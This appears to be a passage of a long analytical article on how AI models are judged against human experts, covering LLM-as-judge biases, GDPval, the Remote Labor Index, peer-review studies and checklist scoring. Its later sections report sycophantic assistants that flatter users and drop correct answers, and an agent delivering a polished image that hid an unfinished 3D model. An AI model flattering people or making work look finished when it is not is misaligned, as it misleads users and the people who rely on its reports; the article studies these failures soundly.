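When a judge considers two answers almost equal, even a small effect from knowing their sources may settle the choice, and a pairwise comparison records that slight preference as a full win. Knowing the sources probably won't change the outcome if one answer is much better.

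Labels may affect experts less than other people. In the legal experiment, practising lawyers favoured the human label less strongly than students did. In October, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reported a randomised study of doctors that found almost no effect. Internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from.

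If other experts behave like these doctors, imperfect blinding is a minor problem in studies with expert judges, and a model's recognisable style shouldn't change its win rate much. This would also weaken a common defence of models that lose, which is that the judges recognised the model's answers and marked them down. But the result is about trust rather than accuracy. Doctors who trust both sources equally may be judging good advice fairly, or they may be failing to notice when one source is wrong.

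### When the experts prefer the model

In several recent studies, the judges were experts and the models still won. The law professors preferred the models' answers to their colleagues' three times out of four, and physicians scored CaBot's discussions of difficult cases above those of an expert physician. These results are the strongest evidence against the explanation that models win because their judges don't know enough, which the translation studies might suggest.

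Two smaller studies had similar results. *Large language models for promoting physical activity* describes an experiment by Haag and colleagues (2025) with 58 people. Both health professionals and lay people rated GPT's messages encouraging exercise as more appropriate, engaging and effective than those written by health professionals. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* summarises a study of relationship advice in which lay participants found ChatGPT's answers more helpful than those of relationship experts, and professional therapists also judged ChatGPT's answers helpful and empathetic.

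If people preferred models mainly because they lacked expertise, the models' lead should disappear whenever experts judge. It did for the 2020 translations and the prompted fiction, but not in these studies, so a lack of expertise can't explain every result. When experts prefer a model's answers, the more likely explanations are that those answers are better, that the human answers were weak, or that experts share lay people's taste for the model's style.

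Judges can also be experts without using their expertise. Freitag and colleagues gave professional translators full documents and a list of error types to look for, and those who marked errors had to point to each one. A law professor who chooses between two answers in 45 seconds is just as qualified but has no such help. In Läubli and colleagues' study, experienced translators who had the Chinese text showed no clear preference for the human version when they judged one sentence at a time.

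Scoring by specific criteria can also reveal weaknesses that an overall preference might hide. The Decoder reported in 2026 on an evaluation of Google DeepMind's AI co-clinician, a system that talks with patients. The evaluation scored more than 140 aspects of each consultation. The system matched or beat primary care physicians on 68 of them, but experienced physicians did better overall, especially at catching warning signs and guiding important physical examinations. This task was harder than answering a written question, so the physicians' advantage doesn't contradict the earlier results. A judge who has to score the handling of warning signs separately is more likely to notice a missed one than a judge who only chooses between two pleasant, well-organised consultations.

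Experts can also accept a model's mistakes when they have time to think. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to judge the quality of its answers. The physicians then diagnosed six written cases and could consult an AI for advice. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the AI's six suggestions. In one case, the patient had the symptoms and blood test results of myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disorder, but the AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease, and cited a test that the physicians had never seen.

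The physicians given flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given only accurate ones. In an earlier study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, which Bihorac also describes, 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had relied on did little to help.

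These trials measured the physicians' own diagnoses rather than their preference between two answers. A judge who sees a correct human answer beside the model's might spot the model's error more easily. But the physicians had the patient's details and every reason to get the diagnosis right. An expert judge who chooses after a minute or two could also accept a wrong answer because it is confident and well written, and that choice would raise the model's win rate.

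## What changes when the judge is another model?

Expert judges are slow and expensive. GDPval's professionals took more than an hour per comparison on average, and each model went through 1,980 comparisons, so judging a single model took roughly 2,000 hours of professional work. A model judge is much cheaper, and researchers can rerun it whenever a new model comes out. But a model judge has more in common with the model being judged than with the person it is compared to.

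### How a model judge works

Researchers give the judge model a prompt containing the task, two answers labelled A and B, and an instruction to choose the better one or, in some tests, to call a tie. A program then counts the verdicts.

Judging office files takes more preparation. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs a leaderboard called GDPval-AA on GDPval's public tasks. It converts each document into both text and images, so that the judge can read it and also see its layout. It also gives the judge the task's reference files. Comparisons that involve audio or video go to a Gemini model, which can process them directly.

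Model judges became popular after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers with people's. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. But models wrote both answers in every pair, so the result didn't show that GPT-4 could judge fairly between a model's answer and a person's.

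### Order, length and self-preference

The same study described three biases. One is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases, and an early version of Claude in 24%. Newer judges seem much less affected by order. In a 2026 study of peer reviews, described below, swapping the order changed GPT-5.5's verdict in only 2 of 134 pairs. However, those pairs were unevenly matched, and order matters most when two answers are about equally good.

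Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content warrants. Zheng and colleagues padded some answers with reworded copies of their own points. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded answer about nine times out of ten, and GPT-4 did about one time in ten. However, the AlpacaEval experiments showed that ordinary detail could still easily sway GPT-4's judgments. The markdown test in *Judging the Judges* (2026) showed that formatting can have a similar effect.

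Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could often tell their own summaries from other writers'. Training models to get better at this also increased their preference for their own summaries. This suggests the judges were responding to something familiar in the text, although a model could also favour its own summaries because it wrote them to the same standard it judges by.

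Recent measurements of self-preference are more reassuring. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to assess AI-written reviews of scientific papers, and checked whether each judge rated reviews by its own developer's models more favourably than the other judges did. For several reviewers built on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the estimates ranged from about three points against the judge's own family to one point in its favour, and none was clearly above zero. Artificial Analysis ran a similar check on the judges in a test of legal work and found minimal bias.

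Model judges can also fail in cruder ways, and empty answers have scored highly on some automatic tests.

### Favouring machine-written text

The most important bias for comparisons with experts is a preference for machine-written text, whichever model wrote it. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) tested for this by asking models to choose between two products, academic papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models tended to choose the option a model had described, and their preference was stronger than that of people who faced the same choices.

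The models' descriptions might simply have been better, and if people had favoured them as strongly as the model judges did, there would be little reason to suspect the judges. People's weaker preference doesn't prove that the model judges were wrong, but it does mean that replacing human judges with models is likely to raise a model's win rate against people.

The usual checks for self-preference can't detect a bias towards machine-written text that all the model judges share. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* compares model judges with one another, and it acknowledges that its test can only detect a preference specific to one judge. If the judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all favoured machine-written text equally, the test would not detect it.

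A model judge's preference for traits that models share does little harm when it compares models with each other, because both sides benefit, but it gives a model an advantage over a human expert. A model judge can therefore be very good at ranking models and still be unreliable about whether any of them matches an expert.

### GDPval's automated grader

OpenAI released an automated grader along with GDPval's public tasks. It agrees with the expert judges 66% of the time, while two experts agree with each other 71% of the time. Under the simple assumptions that gave each expert an 82% chance of picking the better answer, the grader's chance would be about 75%.

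An agreement rate doesn't show whether a grader's disagreements with experts favour the model or the professionals. Suppose experts prefer the model's work in 50 of 100 comparisons, and a grader agrees with them in 66. If the 34 disagreements are split evenly, the grader also gives the model a win rate of 50%. If they all favour the model, the win rate is 84%, and if they all favour the professionals, it is 16%.

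To find out whether a model judge can stand in for experts, researchers need to measure how often it agrees with them, separately for cases where the experts preferred the model-written answer and cases where they preferred the human-written one.

### Professionals in a league of models

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis released GDPval-AA v2, which put people and models on the same Elo scale, with human performance set at 1000. It also replaced the single model judge with a rotating panel of leading models. Elo's formula converts each model's lead over the human baseline into an expected score against the professionals, with a tie counting as half a win.

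| Model | GDPval-AA v2 rating | Expected score against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1818 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1638 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1531 | 96% |

Of these three models, OpenAI's own GDPval figures from April include only GPT-5.5. It won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with professionals, which is probably a score of about 74% if each tie counts as half a win. A 74% score is equivalent to an Elo lead of about 180 points, and even counting every tie as a win would give a lead of only 300. GDPval-AA gave GPT-5.5 a lead of 531.

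The judges may not explain this difference, because the test setups also differed. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, in its own software, with web search, a tool for running code and up to 250 turns per task. OpenAI used its own setup, which may have produced better or worse files. OpenAI also didn't say who judged GPT-5.5, so the 84.9% may not have come from human judges. A fair test would show the same pairs of files to professionals and to the panel.

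The 96% is also largely a prediction. Artificial Analysis says its system starts with a varied set of comparisons and then concentrates on contestants with similar ratings, because those matches are the most informative about the ranking. If the system treated the professionals' files like any other contestant's, GPT-5.5 would have been compared directly with them only occasionally. Most of its estimated lead would then come from a chain of results in which it beat somewhat weaker models, those models beat still weaker ones, and the weakest beat the professionals.

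A preference for machine-written text would enter that chain wherever a model is compared with a person, and would raise every model's rating relative to the professionals by the same amount. Suppose, for illustration, that it multiplied a model's odds against a human opponent by four. Every model would then gain about 240 points on the professionals. Without the bias, GPT-5.5's expected score would be 84% instead of 96%, but the models would rank in the same order, so the ranking would not reveal the bias.

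The level of an Elo rating depends heavily on such choices. In early June, before the switch to v2, Artificial Analysis rated Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769, according to an archived page. Two weeks later both ratings were about 240 to 250 points lower, but the gap between them had hardly changed.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, criticised GDPval AA v2 on the day it came out. He objected to its reliance on AI judges and to the unclear origin of the human rating, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026).

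### From a human anchor to a model anchor

Artificial Analysis used the human anchor for about three months. In September 2026, it introduced v2.1, which instead fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, at 1600. Artificial Analysis gave no reason in its description of the change.

The professionals had probably become a poor reference point. When a model beats them in almost every comparison, a few verdicts can move its rating a long way. A 98% expected score corresponds to a lead of 676 points and a 99% score to a lead of 798, so one extra loss in a hundred comparisons lowers its rating by about 120 points. A model that wins some matches and loses others against the leading contestants is a much steadier reference point.

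The new version also estimates how reliable the judges are, using a method called Crowd-BT. In its standard form, Crowd-BT combines the Bradley–Terry model with the earlier formula for judges' mistakes. This corrects for random mistakes, which make contestants look more evenly matched than they are. But the method assumes that mistakes are equally likely in either direction, so it can't remove a preference for machine-written text.

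In late November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Their margins of error are about 26 points either way, so the order of the three is uncertain. The new ratings measure models against one another, on a scale with a different anchor from the earlier one. They therefore don't show that Claude Opus 5.5 leads the professionals by 866 points, or that it is only slightly better than Claude Fable 5 was in June.

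### Paid reviewers against Claude

In October 2026, Harvard researchers King and Worthington reported an even more lopsided result in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They compared AI-written and human reviews of 124 unpublished papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on drafts before they submit them to a journal.

The human baseline was unusually strong. Experts in the field chose the reviewers, who were well paid and knew that good reviews could lead to more work. They were told to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive suggestions. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

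Claude Opus 4.8 wrote reviews under two conditions. In one, it had only the paper and the human reviewers' guidelines. In the other, it had a specially written prompt and searched the web about 12 times per review. To avoid self-preference, King and Worthington chose GPT-5.5, a model from another developer, as the judge. One of its tasks was to choose the better of two reviews after seeing only the reviews.

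Because ten papers had two human reviews, there were 134 pairs. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's web-assisted review in 132 of them. In the other two, its choice changed when the researchers swapped the order of the reviews. EconoTimes also reports that the study's main text gives 132 wins out of 132 decided pairs, while a figure appears to show 134 out of 134. The difference hardly affects the result.

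Human judges also preferred the AI reviews, but less often than GPT-5.5 did. Three former journal editors each compared ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing who had written the reviews, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, or 87%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 70% to 95%, but if it were as high as GPT-5.5's, the editors would very rarely have chosen the human review four times.

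The gap between 87% and nearly 100% could plausibly arise because GPT-5.5 favours machine-written text or because the editors made more random mistakes. If Claude's review were better in every pair and the editors chose wrongly about one time in eight, they would still have chosen it 87% of the time. The editors' verdicts are good evidence that the AI reviews would win with human judges too, but they can't show whether GPT-5.5 exaggerated the lead, or by how much.

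A model judged 134 pairs and people made 30 judgments in the comparisons covered by Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026), a PsyPost news article. The article mentions both kinds of judge, but someone who read only the headline could easily assume that people had made most of the comparisons.

The editors hadn't read the papers, so they could tell whether a criticism was clear and useful but often not whether it was right. King and Worthington addressed this by checking the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. Claims were judged incorrect in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) for the AI reviews written without tools and 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviews. These error rates are more persuasive than either set of preferences, because fluent prose alone can't make a claim match the manuscript. However, they don't show which reviews raised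 the more important problems, and a reviewer can keep the error rate low by making safe points.

King and Worthington cite Laurito and colleagues on the concern that AI judges may favour AI text. To test for this, they had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. This is a sensible way to separate style from content, although rewriting can also change the content. They report that the AI reviews were better "by every measure we could construct". On the paper's web page, they put the AI's share of wins at between 87% and 100% in every area of reviewing they examined.

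*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several objections from other researchers. A model generated the categories on which the reviews were judged, the study gives no statistic for how well the model and human judges agreed on them, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. The objection about categories applies more to the scores for particular areas than to the overall choice between two reviews. The editors' possible lack of expertise is more serious, because an editor from another field may be impressed by a long list of plausible criticisms that a specialist would consider trivial. Erz nevertheless thinks language models are excellent at reviewing papers and uses them for that.

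Specialists can catch trivial criticisms if they assess each one separately, but this takes a long time. In CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, 45 scientists rated the correctness, significance and evidence of criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals. They spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, or nearly ten minutes on each.

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons with opposite results. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two blinded editors rated AI reviews higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria.

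### Checking a judge against the law professors

Before Salinas and colleagues used Llama-4 Maverick to rank further models, they checked it against the majority verdicts of the contracts professors. Using the majority is sensible because it removes some of individual professors' random mistakes. But a high match rate is weaker evidence of good judgment when one side usually wins. The professors preferred the models' answers in about three quarters of their comparisons with colleagues' answers, so a judge that always picked the model's answer, without reading either one, would match the professors' preference about three quarters of the time or more on those pairs. To show that it can recognise a good human answer, a judge has to do well on the remaining quarter.

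A bias towards machine-written answers is a smaller problem for ranking new models, which is how the study used its judge. If Llama-4 Maverick has this bias, it probably favours the answers of most models, so its ranking could still be about right. But its verdicts are weaker evidence of how far those models are ahead of the professors.

### Swapping the order and mixing the judges

Position bias is the easiest of these problems to fix. Researchers can run every comparison twice with the order reversed, and count a changed verdict as a tie or as undecided, as King and Worthington did. Artificial Analysis assigns the labels A and B at random, which requires half as many runs and stops either side from benefiting on average, but leaves the position-driven verdicts in the data as noise. If a judge decides 20% of comparisons by position alone, a model that should win 90% will have a measured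 win rate of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%.

Using judges from several developers reduces the effect of self-preference. GDPval-AA currently uses GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 as judges, and one of the three decides each comparison. For its test of legal work, Artificial Analysis has all three judges grade every item and averages their verdicts, which costs more but reduces random mistakes.

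The choice of panel can still change the result. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* recalculated its scores after removing one judge at a time. Removing Google's judge hurt the leading system most, lowering its score from 70.6% to 63.3% and its lead over a GPT-5.5 reviewer from 9.3 points to 2.6. The leading system combines models from all three of the judges' developers, so the panel had no unrelated judge with which to test for self-preference.

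When models are compared with people, every model judge is the same kind of system as one of the two sides, so adding judges from more developers doesn't make the panel neutral. Only human verdicts can show whether the panel as a whole favours machine-written text.

### Correcting a model judge with human verdicts

Suppose a model judge makes 2,000 comparisons and prefers the model's answer in 75% of them. Experts then judge a random 200 of the same pairs, with these invented results:

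| | Judge chose the model's answer | Judge chose the human answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts preferred the model's answer | 102 | 18 | 120 |
| Experts preferred the human answer | 50 | 30 | 80 |

The judge's sensitivity is the share of the experts' choices for the model that it also chose, which is 102/120, or 85%. Its specificity is the same share for the human answers, 30/80, or 37.5%. If p is the win rate that the experts would have given, the judge reaches its own figure by agreeing with some of their choices for the model and overruling some of their choices for the human:

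observed = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend for model judges:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.75 + 0.375 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.375 − 1) = 0.125 / 0.225, or about 56%. The experts would probably have called the contest close to even, although the win rate from the judge was 75%.

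The corrected figure is very uncertain, though, because the specificity comes from only 80 pairs and could easily be 10 points higher or lower. A specificity of 47.5% would give a corrected win rate of 69%, and one of 27.5% would give 20%. The formula works well when the judge usually agrees with the experts, both when they prefer the model's answer and when they prefer the human's. It works badly when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 100%, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

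The Harvard study is an extreme case because GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every pair it decided. If the editors saw the same pairs, it must have disagreed with them in nearly every case where they preferred the human review. Its sensitivity would then be close to 100% and its specificity close to zero, so correcting the win rate for its errors would mean dividing by a number close to zero. A judge that always chose the AI review, regardless of content, would have produced the same 132 verdicts. The evidence that the AI reviews were better therefore has to come from the editors and the check of the claims.

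A simpler correction avoids the division. In the random sample of 200, the judge chose the model's answer 76% of the time and the experts chose it 60% of the time, so the judge overstated the model's win rate by 16 points. Subtracting 16 points from the judge's overall 75% gives an estimate of 59%. This works even for a judge that always picks the model, because the corrected figure is then the rate at which the experts chose the model's answer in the sample.

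Whether the model judge saves any work depends on how often it disagrees with the experts. In this example they disagree on 34% of pairs, about as often as GDPval's automated grader disagrees with its experts. The corrected estimate has a margin of error of about eight points. The experts' 200 verdicts alone give a margin of about seven, so researchers would do slightly better to ignore the judge's 2,000 comparisons. If the judge disagreed with the experts on only 10% of pairs, the margin would fall to about five points, and the extra comparisons would be worth making.

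## Do preferred answers prove better when they are checked or used?

In most of these studies, judges compare two texts, but nobody files the legal brief, follows the medical advice or runs the proposed experiment to see what happens. A few groups have asked whether a client would accept the work, checked it against a list of requirements, or carried out what it proposes. These checks test whether judges prefer better answers and whether the tasks in a comparison represent the expert's work.

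### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents (models that can use software and work through many steps) on 240 projects. Most were past jobs by Upwork freelancers, who had worked an average of more than 2,300 hours through the site. The projects took an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $633, but half took 11.5 hours or less.

Three judges compared the agent's files with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether the agent's work fulfilled the brief as well as the freelancer's and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The share of projects that pass is therefore a win-or-tie rate, where a tie also requires that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

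In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. These were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2%. Many failures were obvious, such as videos that ran for 8 seconds when the brief asked for 8 minutes. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%.

Mazeika and colleagues describe the judging as highly reliable because the judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. That agreement is weak evidence of reliability when almost all the work fails, because judges who each accepted 3% of it at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The better reason to trust the low scores is that a failure like an 8-second video is hard to misjudge.

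Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in a July 2026 update. Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026) gives 16.1%, but that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November, Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) cited Anthropic's launch comparisons, in which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 about 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra about 20.8%.

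The latest figure, 41.3%, is still below parity, but it is up sharply from 2.5% about a year earlier, so the launch result is out of date as evidence of what AI can't do.

Some of the rise came from better testing conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work before submission. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the researchers had extended the time limit and installed more software.

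### Why GDPval gave such different scores

In February 2026, the top scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's GDPval figures and the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* show the same gap when the same model is compared on both benchmarks.

| Model | GDPval, wins and ties | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
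| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The test setups differed, and GPT-5.2 ran at a lower reasoning setting on the Remote Labor Index. These differences could explain a few points, but hardly a gap of nearly 80 points.

The freelance projects took people about four times as long on average as GDPval's tasks, but a rough calculation suggests that length alone doesn't explain the gap. If a project four times as long amounts to four GDPval tasks in a row, and GPT-5.5 has to match the professional on all of them, its chance would be 0.849⁴, or about 52%, still far above 6.3%.

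The Center for AI Safety also found that agents' success rate did not fall as projects got longer. Agents failed at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. On GDPval, win rates fell as tasks got longer, so length may matter more for office work than for this mixture of projects.

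The acceptance standard is an even less likely explanation. A GDPval judge who slightly prefers the professional's work records a loss, even if the model's work is usable. Remote Labor Index judges must reject work that doesn't meet the brief as well as the professional's does, or that is so much worse that a client would refuse it. They therefore have some room to pass work that is only slightly less polished. GDPval's severity ratings implied that about 82% of GPT-5's work was usable, although only 39% won or tied. Asking judges whether the work was acceptable would therefore probably have raised GDPval's scores.

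The remaining difference is the kind of work. GDPval tasks mostly require text and office files, while the freelance projects include 3D models, animation, architecture and music. Brand and Burnham describe a project that requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of the earbuds' features. An agent doing this has to operate design software, look at the result and fix what is wrong. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents were particularly weak at checking and correcting visual or interactive work. The agents' few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for data visualisations.

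The results of the two tests are therefore compatible. GPT-5.5 could match professionals on many office documents and still fail at most multimedia projects. Neither percentage measures its performance across professional work as a whole, because both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out projects that require talking to a client.

The tests also rank the same model first among the three. As OpenAI's models won more comparisons on GDPval, they also completed more freelance projects. Win rates can evidently track real improvement even when their level poorly predicts performance on other work.

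### A convincing picture of a bathroom

One freelance project asked for a floor plan and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image, but the Center for AI Safety found that it came from an image generator. The 3D model it was supposed to be rendered from was malformed and had no surface textures. Someone comparing only the pictures could easily have missed this, but a client who opened the model to move the sink would have noticed at once.

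The Center for AI Safety built a model judge to open the files and inspect them as a client would. It set the judge's threshold so that the overall pass rate for four earlier systems matched the human judges' 3.3%, then tried the judge on two newer models.

| Model | Passed by human judges | Passed by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The model judge still ranked the systems almost correctly, but it passed more than twice as many of the newer models' deliverables as people did. The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the judge's difficulty with professional software, which also limits the agents. If that's right, the newer models' ability to make work look finished had improved faster than their ability to finish it.

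Human judges could make the same mistake if they don't open the files or don't know how to use the software. The Remote Labor Index's judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison, which may be too short now that failures are less obvious. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement between judges to fall as the agents' work gets more complex, and suggest using more experienced judges and giving them more time.

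### Research ideas before and after the experiments

A research idea is especially hard to judge by reading, because its value depends on experiments that nobody has run yet. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), over 100 natural language processing researchers wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing their source. The reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

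Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from that study. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, from either an expert or an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

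| Average score out of 10 | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas before the experiments | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| Human ideas before the experiments | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| AI ideas afterwards | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas afterwards | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |

The effectiveness scores are the most revealing, because reviewers could only predict how well a method would work before the experiments but could see the results afterwards. Their predictions for the human ideas were right on average, but they overestimated the AI ideas by nearly two points.

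The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure, and their scores fell more than the human ideas' scores did, by too much for chance to explain. The evidence that the human ideas turned out better is weaker. The human ideas' lead is statistically significant on most measures if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but not if each idea counts once. The second method is sounder because reviews of the same project aren't independent.

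Si and colleagues took care to make the comparison fair. Reviewers thought that the researchers had followed the human and AI ideas about equally faithfully, and gave the code for both the same average score. However, researchers with human ideas spent 113 hours on them and those with AI ideas spent 94, and the extra effort may have helped the human ideas a little. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long obsolete, so the result doesn't show that a current model's ideas would disappoint in the same way.

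It does show that experts can misjudge quality in the model's favour, even when they are blinded and judging work in their own field. For both AI and human ideas, scores given before the experiments mostly predicted later scores only weakly. Among the AI ideas, those that had seemed most exciting beforehand even tended to score somewhat worse afterwards.

How far this applies to written answers depends on how much a reader can check. A reader who has the original article can check nearly everything that matters about a summary. But the value of a treatment plan, a legal strategy or a business forecast depends partly on what happens later, so a reader's preference is weaker evidence of that value.

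### Agreement and flattery

People may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it endorses a user's mistaken belief or praises poor work to please them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found this behaviour in five AI assistants. For example, the assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

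The researchers traced part of the problem to human preferences. In a dataset of human comparisons like those developers use for RLHF, agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. People usually preferred correct answers to sycophantic ones, but they sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

OpenAI had the same problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. According to its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well on standard tests and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results and user reactions, then began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered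 people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The testers' vague unease turned out to be better evidence than the users' approval. OpenAI believed that one cause of the model's sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

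Sycophancy is probably a smaller problem in most comparisons with experts, because the judge usually isn't the person who asked the question. A law professor has no reason to prefer an answer that confirms a student's misunderstanding, and is well placed to notice the mistake. The risk is greater when patients, clients or users of a public arena judge answers to their own questions, because they may prefer a model's answer if the expert tells them something unwelcome and the model doesn't.

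### Checklists

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by having experts decide in advance what a correct answer must contain. GDP.pdf, a test by the data company Surge AI, does this for questions about professional documents. It uses 100 PDFs totaling 4,592 pages, and the evidence for an answer may be spread over text, tables, charts and footnotes. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria, and an answer earns credit only if it satisfies every criterion for its task.

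In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 26.2%. It gave no human score.

A model can score this low while meeting most of the criteria. If there is one task per PDF, each task has about 13 criteria. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 13 in about 34% of tasks (0.92¹³). Real errors probably cluster, so GPT-6 Astra may have met fewer than 92% of the criteria, but many of its answers could still have missed only one or two.

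By the same arithmetic, an expert who met each criterion 95% of the time would score only about 51%. Without a human score, we therefore can't conclude from the 33.2% that GPT-6 Astra is worse than an expert at this work. The result does show that an answer good enough to win a comparison could still be too incomplete for some purposes. For example, a summary of an insurance policy could get twelve points right but miss an exclusion in a footnote that the reader needs to know about.

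Agents' Last Exam, the test of long professional workflows, also shows how much the scoring rule matters. On the public leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4% but has a pass rate of 45.9%.

Checklists are incomplete because experts can't list everything they care about. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists for the freelance projects and found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they asked judges for an overall verdict. It makes sense to report both checklist scores and comparisons for work that must be both factually complete and well designed, since checklists are better for catching a missing fact and comparisons are better for catching an ugly logo.

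Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work, using a checklist and the standard it sets for its employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the test as 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In a later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six models met the standard for employees. Eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, but the people who set the standard know what the work is for.

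### Rare, expensive mistakes

A few grave mistakes can outweigh a large number of wins. Suppose that using a model's answer instead of an expert's gains one unit of value in 80% of cases. In the other 20% the model's answer is worse. Most of these losses also cost one unit, but 3% of them cost 200, perhaps because a contract omits a crucial clause or a doctor's patient takes the wrong drug. The average result is

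0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × (0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 200) ≈ −0.6

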